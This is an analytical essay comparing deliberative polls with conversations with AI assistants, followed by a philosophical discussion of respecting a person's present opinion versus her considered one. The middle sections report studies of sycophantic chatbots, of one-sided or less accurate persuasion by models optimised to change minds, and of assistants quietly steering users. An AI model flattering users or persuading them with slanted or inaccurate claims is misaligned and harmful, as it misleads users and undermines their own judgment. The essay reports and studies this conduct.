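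The Tanzanian experiment best addresses the concern about self-selection. Of the 401 people invited, 370 came, and Sandefur and colleagues included those who stayed home when they calculated the effect of the invitation, so self-selection can explain very little of the change. For Dallas, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared participants with controls at the start. It found no significant difference on five of seven general political knowledge questions, and virtually none in whether people thought their strongest opponents "have good reasons". That is reassuring, but neither comparison directly measures openness to persuasion. If the Pennsylvania Democrat would never spend a weekend this way, the 69% who ended up supporting the defense of Taiwan may be a poor guide to what she would conclude.

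The briefing is a harder problem because whoever writes it decides which arguments and facts people start from. To guard against bias, organizers rely on the advisory committee, the opposing experts and participants' freedom to raise other points. In Philadelphia, 96% of participants called the briefing materials valuable, but that doesn't show the materials were balanced, since people may not notice a slant.

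Immigration is the obvious case where bias is a worry, because nearly all the movement on the five polarized immigration proposals in Dallas was toward a more welcoming position. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they made every effort to balance the materials and panels. A one-way shift doesn't prove bias, because if one side has better arguments, people who weigh them fairly should move toward it. Opinion on the economic proposals moved to the right, which also counts against a general liberal slant.

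In Tanzania, deliberators moved toward the views of the country's policy elite on one question, turning against cash payments to households. Experts may have influenced them, but they weren't simply deferring, because they still wanted to spend the gas money quickly even though economists traditionally advised saving it. A more direct test would be to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, each approved by the same balanced committee, and see whether they reached different conclusions. If they did, part of what looks like considered judgment would be due to the choices of whoever wrote the briefing. AI assistants could be tested the same way, since many users will read nothing on a question except the assistant's answer.

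### What groups do to their members

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. If most of a group opposes defending Taiwan, most of the arguments its members hear will be against it. Members also compare themselves with one another, and nobody wants to seem less committed than the rest. By this account, the Philadelphia weekend should have strengthened the Democrats' initial position on Taiwan, but a majority ended up on the other side.

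Fishkin and colleagues reply that Sunstein's two causes of polarization are weak in a deliberative poll. Random assignment mixes the parties, the briefing supplies arguments the group might not think of, and the confidential questionnaire removes much of the pressure to conform. Some party-level results, such as the Republican shift on zoning, do resemble Sunstein's prediction, but those Republicans deliberated in mixed groups.

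In Tanzania, the organizers formed the groups at random, so some started out more one-sided than others by chance. Sunstein's mechanism would have moved members toward their own group's initial majority, but Sandefur and colleagues found no sign of this.

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examine three distortions: polarization; homogenization, where members' opinions become more alike; and domination, where opinion moves toward the views of more advantaged members. They conclude that all three depend on how organizers design the deliberation. That fits the wider research on group discussion. Mendelberg's review, *The Deliberative Citizen*, found that people sometimes deliberate with empathy and open minds, but that the attempt sometimes backfires. So the findings from deliberative polls shouldn't be generalized to all discussion. An assistant that gave a user only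 her party's arguments would recreate, for one person, the lopsided group discussion that Sunstein describes.

Educated men may dominate a discussion without anybody noticing, if they talk more and sound surer of themselves and others defer to them. In an earlier study of deliberation about oil revenue in São Tomé and Príncipe, the discussion leaders largely determined the results. Sandefur and colleagues therefore told their facilitators to stay mostly passive, and randomly assigned both facilitators and participants to groups. Groups did not move toward the views of their facilitator, their male members or their wealthier members. With only 25 groups, the study might have missed a modest influence, but probably not a strong one.

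The American evidence on this is weaker because it relies on what participants noticed. In Philadelphia, 80% agreed that members of their group had taken part "relatively equally", but people who talk for the same amount of time can still differ in influence.

### A year later

After Dallas, Fishkin and colleagues surveyed participants and controls again in July 2020, in October 2020 and after the presidential election. They averaged each person's answers to the 26 polarized questions into one score, from 0 for the most liberal to 10 for the most conservative. By July, ten months after the event, the scores had moved much of the way back to their starting points. Compared with the control group, the weekend had no lasting effect on the scores. The warmer feelings had mostly faded too, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022).

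Still, in October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the people who had gone to Dallas, compared with 3.8 points among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls did, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and kept learning about politics. The extra Biden support was concentrated among people who had scored slightly left of center before the event. Deliberation may have made them more likely to vote in line with opinions they already held, even though its effect on those opinions had worn off.

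A gap of 24 points is surprisingly large for the effect of one weekend a year earlier. The researchers checked whether different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups and whether participants had judged the government's pandemic response more harshly, but neither explained the gap. The two groups could still have differed at the start in some way the surveys missed. The effect on voting needs to be replicated in another election before anyone relies on it. The fading of opinion change is much less surprising.

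Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading doesn't matter for a deliberative poll, whose purpose is to tell governments what the public thinks when the arguments are fresh. Afterwards people forget things, go back to their usual friends and news sources, and hear about new events. Their argument is a fair defense of the method as public consultation, since a legislature can act on the results the same month.

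An average score is less helpful with an individual, who may hold one view in September and another in July. Suppose the Pennsylvania Democrat came home from Philadelphia in June in favor of defending Taiwan, then changed back by the following spring. If she had forgotten the arguments, her June view would be the more considered one. If she had kept thinking, or learned something new about the risks of a war, her spring view would be. An average score can't distinguish between these cases, but an assistant could ask her why she changed her mind.

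## Do conversations with assistants change opinions the way deliberation does?

Conversations with AI assistants seem to move average opinion in roughly the same directions as deliberative polls. But deliberative polls often also bring people with opposing views closer together, and the best direct comparison found no such effect from assistants. One suspected reason is that assistants tend to agree with whoever is talking to them.

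### Taking the user's side in a dispute

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of agreement, with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed their actions or sided with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to an agreeable version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the rest talked to a critical one.

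Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. The table gives the average rating among people who got agreement minus the average among people who got criticism.

| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
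| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a human or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own conflicts. Agreement also changed what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who got agreement apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who got criticism.

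Participants still rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and people who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their ratings of it but did not weaken its influence.

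The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so nobody can tell how much of each gap came from agreement making people more confident and how much from criticism making them less confident. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as endorsement. A user who reads an even-handed list of arguments about Taiwan might likewise think the assistant agrees with her.

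The evidence for the "dependence" in the title is what people said about future use after one session. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Their five studies had 3,075 participants and included a three-week experiment. They concluded that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. When participants could choose between response styles, a majority chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

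### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on political opinions, in three experiments with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short chat with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers told the chatbot to validate some participants' views and to question others', and gave it no instructions for a third group. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

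Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the questioning chatbot made them less extreme and less certain. The validating chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants enjoyed it more and tended to pick it when given a choice. They saw it as unbiased and the questioning chatbot as highly biased.

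The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts supporting the user's side or the opposing side, while others validated or disagreed with the user without giving facts. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts mainly caused the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly caused the enjoyment. Removing an assistant's compliments would therefore make it less pleasant without much changing its effect on opinion. If the Pennsylvania Democrat doubts that the United States should defend Taiwan, an assistant could make her more opposed by giving her accurate estimates of the deaths and economic losses from a war and omitting the argument that American support deters one.

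An assistant that agrees with everyone pushes different users in opposite directions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether it's just them or movies are getting longer, then asks the same about movies getting shorter, and it predicts an affirming answer both times. On Taiwan, supporters would become more supportive and opponents more opposed, and the average opinion might not move.

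All of these political effects come from chatbots instructed to agree or disagree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments show that strong sycophancy can have these effects, but not that ordinary assistants have them.

### Sycophantic but still useful

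Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary assistant can be sycophantic and still bring people's choices closer together. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they leaned, either chatted with an assistant or didn't, and then decided. The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

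The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with not chatting. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% expected the gap to grow. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the assistant to be more sycophantic, the 29-point difference rose to 59 points, and the narrowing weakened until the result was statistically indistinguishable from not chatting.

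Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the assistant also told people things they hadn't thought of, and this outweighed its bias. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Even a slanted set of arguments can be more balanced than the arguments a user already knows. If the Pennsylvania Democrat has only considered reasons to stay out of a war, an assistant that gives her five more and three reasons to enter it has broadened her view.

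That may be less true of gun control or abortion, where most people have heard the main arguments and belong to a side. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, but a leaning someone formed a minute ago about an unfamiliar problem is probably easier to change than a political conviction. Taiwan is somewhere in between, since many Americans told the Chicago Council they didn't know enough to answer.

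The studies also seem to disagree about what users want, but they compared different things. Cheng's and Rathje's participants preferred assistants that agreed with them to ones that opposed them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like about as much agreement as assistants already offer, which would give developers little reason to increase or reduce it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that user satisfaction can conflict directly with good deliberation, and that developers should judge deliberation tools by the quality of the discussion rather than by engagement.

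### A direct comparison with deliberative polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether assistants and deliberative polls move opinion in the same directions. They used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The proposals included a wealth tax, a $1,000 monthly grant for every adult, new nuclear plants and ranked-choice voting. More than half (36) came from a forum sponsored by Meta and concerned how AI chatbots should behave.

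They then recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each participant rated the proposals in one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models, and rated them again. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Their developers have since replaced all six with newer models. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. The travel chats show how much ratings change when people answer twice and chat with an AI about something unrelated in between.

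The researchers left the models close to their usual settings. They instructed models discussing policy only to keep their name and developer secret. Participants could edit a suggested first message, which asked the model to be a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. Conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said that talking to the model had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 on chatbots, counting movement in either direction.

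For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. If dᵢ is the change in the poll for proposal i, mᵢ is the change after talking to a model, and d̄ and m̄ are the averages across proposals, the correlation is

r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Hewitt and colleagues found that the proposals that gained most support in the polls also tended to gain most in the conversations, both for US policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). If there were really no connection, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about once or twice in a hundred tries. They found no evidence of a link among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), which suggests that something about discussing the topic produced it.

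If the models had been pushing a political slant unrelated to what people conclude when they deliberate, the correlation should have been near zero and could have been negative. This result is decent evidence against one of the worst fears about assistants, at least for these models and topics.

However, a positive correlation does not show that opinion on every proposal moved "in the same direction" or by a similar amount, and a fair number of proposals could have moved in opposite directions. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points. Conversations that changed it by −0.1, 0 and +0.1 points would give a perfect correlation, although their effect was a tenth as large. So would conversations that changed it by +0.5, +1.5 and +2.5 points, although they raised support for the first proposal, which deliberation lowered.

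The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference disappeared once Hewitt and colleagues corrected for running 12 tests. But only about 40 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Participants found GPT-5 less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet it moved their opinions about as much. How much users like an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to how it influences them.

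### Averages that match while people spread apart

Deliberation and conversation had different effects on how far apart people were.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | After deliberative polls | After talking to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on US policy, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

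Deliberation and conversations with an assistant can shift a group's average opinion by the same amount but affect its spread differently. For example, half of a group might start by rating a proposal 4 and the other half 6, for an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If deliberation moves the opponents to 5 and leaves the supporters at 6, the average rises to 5.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5. If an assistant leaves the opponents at 4 and moves the supporters to 7, the average also rises to 5.5, but the standard deviation rises to 1.5. An assistant could have this effect if it gave everyone the same good evidence for the proposal and also told each user that they had been right all along. The flattery would cancel out the evidence for opponents and add to it for supporters.

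Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation for the increased spread but say their analysis doesn't confirm it. The spread grew significantly from before to after the conversations, but the difference from the travel group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Part of the increase may come from answering the same questions twice. The travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so the comparison can't rule out a real effect either.

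The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed on the proposals that divide them. It should have widened if the models had mostly agreed with people, so this is also evidence against strong sycophancy. However, the ordinary assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was clearly sycophantic and still narrowed differences.

Another possibility is that people learned different things. Participants in a deliberative poll all get the same briefing, whereas people talking to an assistant choose what to ask about. If two people are assigned tax reform, one might ask about small businesses and the other about inequality, and their opinions could end up further apart even if every answer was fair. Researchers could test both explanations by making some assistants less agreeable and having others cover a fixed list of points with every user.

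### From similar influence to good influence

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who created the benchmark, explain the reasoning behind it in a blog post, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They ask readers to assume that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion. If an assistant changes opinions in similar ways, they argue, that is a reason to think well of its influence, though other evidence could outweigh it.

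Bad influences can produce the same change in opinion as deliberation. For example, support for giving every adult $1,000 a month is likely to fall once somebody brings up the cost, whether in a fair briefing, in a one-sided lecture or with an invented figure. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that models could be moving people in the right direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side.

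Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that it identifies the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation, but not the effect of the conversation's content, because the participant helps to shape that content. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot, but are unlikely to have the same conversation. To learn whether facts or flattery changed people's minds, researchers have to vary each separately, as Rathje and colleagues did.

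The 65 proposals also provide less independent evidence than 65 unrelated proposals would, because they come from only 12 topics. One topic includes separate proposals to expand solar power, onshore wind and offshore wind. A user who becomes more worried about climate change will probably raise her rating of all three, so they count more like one test than three. The result on US policy depends on six topics, and the result on chatbots on the other six. With so few, one or two topics where the models happened to match the polls could account for much of the correlation.

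Developers train their models to follow rules on some of the chatbot topics in the survey, such as whether chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default. A model's arguments for those rules may therefore match the deliberators' views without having helped anyone think. The travel conversations rule out the effect of simply talking to a chatbot, but not this possibility.

None of the 65 proposals concerns foreign policy. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant information had changed since the polls, and a question about Taiwan could go out of date just as quickly. The 2025 Philadelphia poll, where deliberation raised Pennsylvania Democrats' support for defending Taiwan, could provide a newer comparison. But an equal rise after conversations with assistants would be reassuring only if the assistants hadn't produced it by, say, understating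 the likely casualties.

### Why the benchmark makes a poor training target

Developers often train models to score higher on benchmarks. Hewitt and colleagues advise against doing that with theirs, partly because a model can match the results of deliberation by quite different means. They also think an assistant's influence could sometimes be better than a deliberative poll's. It might have important information that the briefing left out and move people the opposite way for good reason, and training on the benchmark would penalize it for doing so.

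The polls are an uncertain standard. Somebody has to write the briefing, and Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that the comparison assumes a different random sample of the public wouldn't have changed its mind in dramatically different ways. For these reasons they don't consider a correlation of 1 ideal. They would treat a correlation of zero, and especially a negative correlation, as a warning, and look into large disagreements one at a time. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model makes people's beliefs more accurate and whether it represents different viewpoints fairly.

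Training toward the polls carries a more basic danger. A model rewarded for reproducing the Philadelphia result would start the conversation with its conclusion already fixed. It would learn to argue for defending Taiwan using whatever persuaded users, and would treat their own reasoning only as an obstacle.

Kroner Dale and colleagues also plan to screen new models with simulated users, and to run a human experiment only if the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to check the simulation against experimental data first. That check is necessary because Pew's digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, even without having to predict how a conversation would change it.

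### Persuading with facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers reward a model for changing minds in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

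In one method, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the average shift in opinion with open-weight models, and much less with commercial models.

Models persuaded people mostly with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction, as was deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners draw people out about their own experiences. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points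 more persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A user can't check 25 claims in a nine-minute chat, so she may be responding to how much evidence there seems to be.

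Knowing about the user added surprisingly little to a model's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes details such as age, ideology and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. A persuader who wanted to change the Pennsylvania Democrat's mind about Taiwan would gain more from a long list of facts than from knowing her party. Knowing her party could still do harm if an assistant used it to decide which conclusion she should hear.

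Party loyalty also doesn't reliably protect people from a slanted assistant. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from a liberal, conservative or standard version of ChatGPT. In both parties, people who used a biased version leaned toward its side more than those who used the standard version.

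Lasting change isn't proof of good reasoning either. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in Hackenburg's first study retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect. The deliberators in Dallas had mostly gone back to their old opinions within ten months. The periods are too different for a fair comparison, but one-sided persuasion can outlast the conversation.

### Gaining knowledge

Assistants can also leave people better informed. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomized trials with 2,858 people in the UK. According to the summary in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, participants rated how strongly they believed true and false statements about political issues, researched two of four issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements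 again. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

That result can be true even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive models are less accurate, because the two studies measured different things. A persuasive chatbot can make more false claims than an ordinary one and still make enough true ones to improve a user's score on a short set of statements. Hackenburg's models also argued for a position on every issue, while Luettgau's participants were doing research and could steer the conversation toward what they wanted to know.

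In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot built only to inform. It used California's official voter guide to answer questions about the state's November 2024 ballot measures. Voters who used the chatbot were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident than those who used an ordinary digital guide. Rathje's agreeable chatbots had the opposite effect on confidence, although Rathje measured it partly by asking people to compare themselves with others. BallotBot had a vetted source that covered each measure, much like the booklet in a deliberative poll. An assistant answering from its general training has no such source unless its developer supplies one.

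More knowledge doesn't guarantee a more balanced view. The Pennsylvania Democrat could learn ten true facts about the harm a war over Taiwan would cause and none about deterrence, and her score on a quiz about that harm would only improve. A better quiz would include facts that support each side. It would also require her, before and after the conversation, to give the best argument against her own position. If she changed her mind but could explain only one side, the assistant would have persuaded her without helping her weigh the question.

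## Does respect attach to the opinion a person holds or the one they would reach?

An assistant that helps the Pennsylvania Democrat weigh a war over Taiwan may lead her to change her opinion. Some people would call that respectful, because she ends up with a better-founded view. Others would say that respecting her means accepting the opinion she first gave. Political philosophers have debated much the same question for two and a half centuries, mostly about elected representatives.

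### Burke at Bristol

Edmund Burke gave his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, just after winning a seat in Parliament for the city. Bristol's other new member had told the voters that he favored binding instructions from them, and Burke disagreed. Burke said a member should stay in close touch with his constituents, give their wishes "great weight" and put their interests before his own. But he argued that a member also owes them his judgment, as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion.

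A delegate follows the preferences of the people represented, while a trustee follows their own judgment. Burke is the classic defender of the trustee. He granted that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he thought government was a matter of reason, so it made no sense to decide before the discussion, or to leave the decision to people three hundred miles away who couldn't hear the arguments.

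Only part of Burke's argument applies to an assistant. Burke had to vote on laws for the whole country, so he had duties to people outside Bristol, whereas an assistant advising one voter casts no vote. Burke's voters were also three hundred miles from the debate, while a user can hear the arguments in the same conversation. His objection to deciding before discussing is a good reason for her to hear them first, but not for the assistant to decide for her afterwards.

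Burke's voters could also punish him. He went against their wishes on several issues, including trade with Ireland. The editor of the Econlib edition of the speech thinks Burke was probably right, but voters were so discontented that he withdrew from the 1780 election and took a safe seat from a patron. A user can drop an assistant too, but only if she notices that it has been substituting its judgment for hers.

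Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, traced Burke's confidence to his view that an interest is objective and "unattached" to what anybody wants. If Bristol's interest is a fact like the depth of its harbor, a wise member of Parliament can find it without asking the city's voters. That model works poorly for deciding how much danger to accept for the sake of a distant democracy, because the answer depends partly on what the voter cares about.

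Pitkin thought neither the delegate role nor the trustee role was enough. A pure delegate has no guidance when people have no opinion, and a pure trustee may look after people well without representing them, as a parent does with a small child. She concluded that a representative should act in people's interests while staying responsive to their wishes, and owes them an explanation when the two conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she advised against resolving the paradox of combining these roles and wanted citizens to protect the autonomy of both representatives and the people they represent. An assistant could follow her advice by judging which arguments are worth the user's time, leaving the conclusion to the user, and saying openly when it thinks the user is mistaken.

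### The case for the opinion she holds

Someone who thinks the assistant should go by the user's present opinion could argue as follows.

1. An adult has authority over her own views. She doesn't need anyone's approval of how she reached them.
2. Anyone who acts on the view she would hold, instead of the one she does hold, replaces her authority with their own estimate.
3. People with power can use such an estimate to do what they like and call it her "real" will.

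The first premise is open to doubt because a present opinion may have very little to do with the person who holds it. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) describes an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They played people an annoying noise and asked whether they would listen to it again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number, so that 356 became $3.56. Then they asked for the lowest payment each person would accept. People whose numbers were above the median wanted 60% more than people whose numbers were below it. Sugden also reports that when people face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time.

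Sugden defends acting on preferences like these anyway. On a hot day he buys a sweet drink he would normally avoid, and he would have passed it by if the shop had put it on a lower shelf. His wish for the drink is unstable, but when he thinks it over, he still endorses his wish to be free to act on such preferences.

Sugden develops the argument with an imaginary man called Joe, whose taste for risk depends on his mood. When unhappy, Joe pays £11 for a lottery ticket, and when happy he sells it back for £9. In either mood, he would rather make neither trade than buy the ticket and sell it at a loss. Any weighted average of his preferences in the two moods favors blocking one of the trades. Sugden would let Joe make both, because each time Joe does what he wants to do, and he may value that more than avoiding a £2 loss.

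This is a good defense of shoppers, but Burke's distinction between will and judgment limits how well it applies to politics. Nobody else has to drink what Sugden buys, whereas an opinion about Taiwan is a claim about what a whole country should do, and other people would suffer most of the harm if it were wrong. The user still has authority over her views, since that authority never depended on her being right. But it supports mirroring less than it seems to, because she can also use it to change her views.

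The second premise has to account for people who have made a mistake. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi, who defends informed preferences, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is better than medicine A, but B won't work on his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi says that Ron's informed preference is for A. A doctor who gave Ron B would be doing what he asked, but wouldn't be helping him recover, which is why he wanted medicine.

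But the doctor can simply tell Ron the facts. Ron will then ask for A himself, and nobody will have to act on a hypothetical preference. John Stuart Mill reached the same conclusion in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, a bystander may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, but otherwise should warn him and, in most cases, let him choose. The case for following a hypothetical view is strongest when nobody can ask the person, as with incapacitated patients.

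The third premise comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), which traces how the harmless wish to be one's own master can become an excuse for tyranny. People first separate their rational self from their passing impulses and call the rational self the "real" one. They then identify it with something larger, such as a nation, a church or a class. Whoever speaks for that larger body can then force people to do things they bitterly resist and tell them they have chosen it. Berlin calls the central step a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

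An assistant that told the Pennsylvania Democrat she "really" supports defending Taiwan, because 69% of deliberating Democrats did, would take the same steps on a small scale. It would replace her opinion with the one she would hold if informed, and then replace that with her group's.

Berlin accepted that coercing people for the sake of justice or public health can be justifiable when they would pursue the goal themselves if they were more enlightened. His opponents can reply that tyrants' abuse of this idea therefore doesn't show that it is always wrong. Berlin's answer is that overriding someone for her own good is different from claiming that she willed it. People who admit to overriding her have to justify themselves, and she can argue back, whereas people who claim to be carrying out her will have defined her objection away. His argument therefore rules out presenting an estimate of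 her considered judgment as her opinion, but not making the estimate.

Deferring to a person's present opinions can also hide the power that shaped them. Berlin points out that if freedom means only being able to do what one wants, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" can make people free by conditioning them to want less. Likewise, a company whose assistant had nudged a user toward an opinion for months could then defer to that opinion and say it was only respecting her.

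### The case for the judgment she would reach

The opposite case has four premises.

1. People want to be right by their own standards.
2. The opinion someone holds now may rest on a mistake.
3. Some wants should be filtered out before they count.
4. Some wants are the product of deprivation.

If all this is true, respecting the user means paying attention to the view she would hold with these faults removed.

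Harsanyi gives a reason to accept the first premise. He says people want real success and affection, and wouldn't settle for an illusion even if they could never tell the difference. Similarly, if the Pennsylvania Democrat opposes defending Taiwan because she thinks the defense would fail, she presumably wants to know whether it would.

But wanting to be right is compatible with wanting to work it out for oneself. Harsanyi's own theory has room for this. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), he assigns a value V to free personal choice, on top of the value W of what the choice leads to. If the best option is worth W\* and another is worth W\*\*, a person may still take the second as long as

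W\*\* + V ≥ W\*

He was answering the complaint that utilitarians could never read a novel while there were poor people to help. The same reasoning could apply to opinions, since a person might accept a slightly less accurate view in order to form it herself. That is a reason to avoid handing her a verdict, but an assistant can still help by offering facts and arguments, which can make her view more accurate while she does the choosing.

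Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in what they do, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He meant this to leave the person in charge, since his principle of preference autonomy holds that only a person's own wants can ultimately determine what is good or bad for them.

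Nobody can observe a true preference. Harsanyi calls informed preferences "theoretical constructs", and whoever constructs them can substitute their own. His discussion of painkillers shows how easily that could happen. He presumes that most patients in severe pain would choose to keep taking strong drugs, but Freud refused them in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. Harsanyi's rule is to accept the patient's own careful judgment. A prediction based on other patients would have been wrong about Freud, even if they had all been perfectly informed. A prediction based on the 69% could likewise be wrong about an individual Democrat, since 31% of the Democrats who deliberated in Philadelphia did not end up supporting Taiwan's defense.

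Defenders can reply that an assistant can correct a user's mistake without constructing the whole of her true preference. If she thinks Taiwan has no army, the assistant can tell her that it does and see whether her opinion changes. Whether or not it changes, she is left with an opinion she actually holds.

Harsanyi also sets aside preferences that people adopt because they seem fashionable and may eventually believe are their own. Party opinions are sometimes like this. But an outsider can't easily tell a borrowed opinion from a sincere one, and claiming to do so is close to claiming to know the user's real self. An assistant would do better to ask the user whether she would think the same if her party's leaders changed their position.

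The third premise concerns wants that more information wouldn't remove. Harsanyi would leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of any calculation of the public good. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from the same problem. A theory that only adds up satisfied wants treats feeding the hungry the same as indulging a sadist. Legal rights deal with this by blocking certain results, whatever the majority wants. Goodin would also filter the preferences that go into the decision, because counting a wish to humiliate people disrespects them even if the wish loses. He offers five grounds for filtering, each meant to rest on people's own preferences or on the reasons for counting preferences at all.

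- People's choices sometimes misreport what they want, for instance when they lack information.
- People may agree to give up meddling in each other's lives if everyone else does too.
- People have preferences about their preferences, and may wish they didn't want something.
- Some preferences follow from others, even if the person doesn't admit it.
- The reason for counting preferences at all is sympathy with other people, and sympathy can't require helping someone to be cruel.

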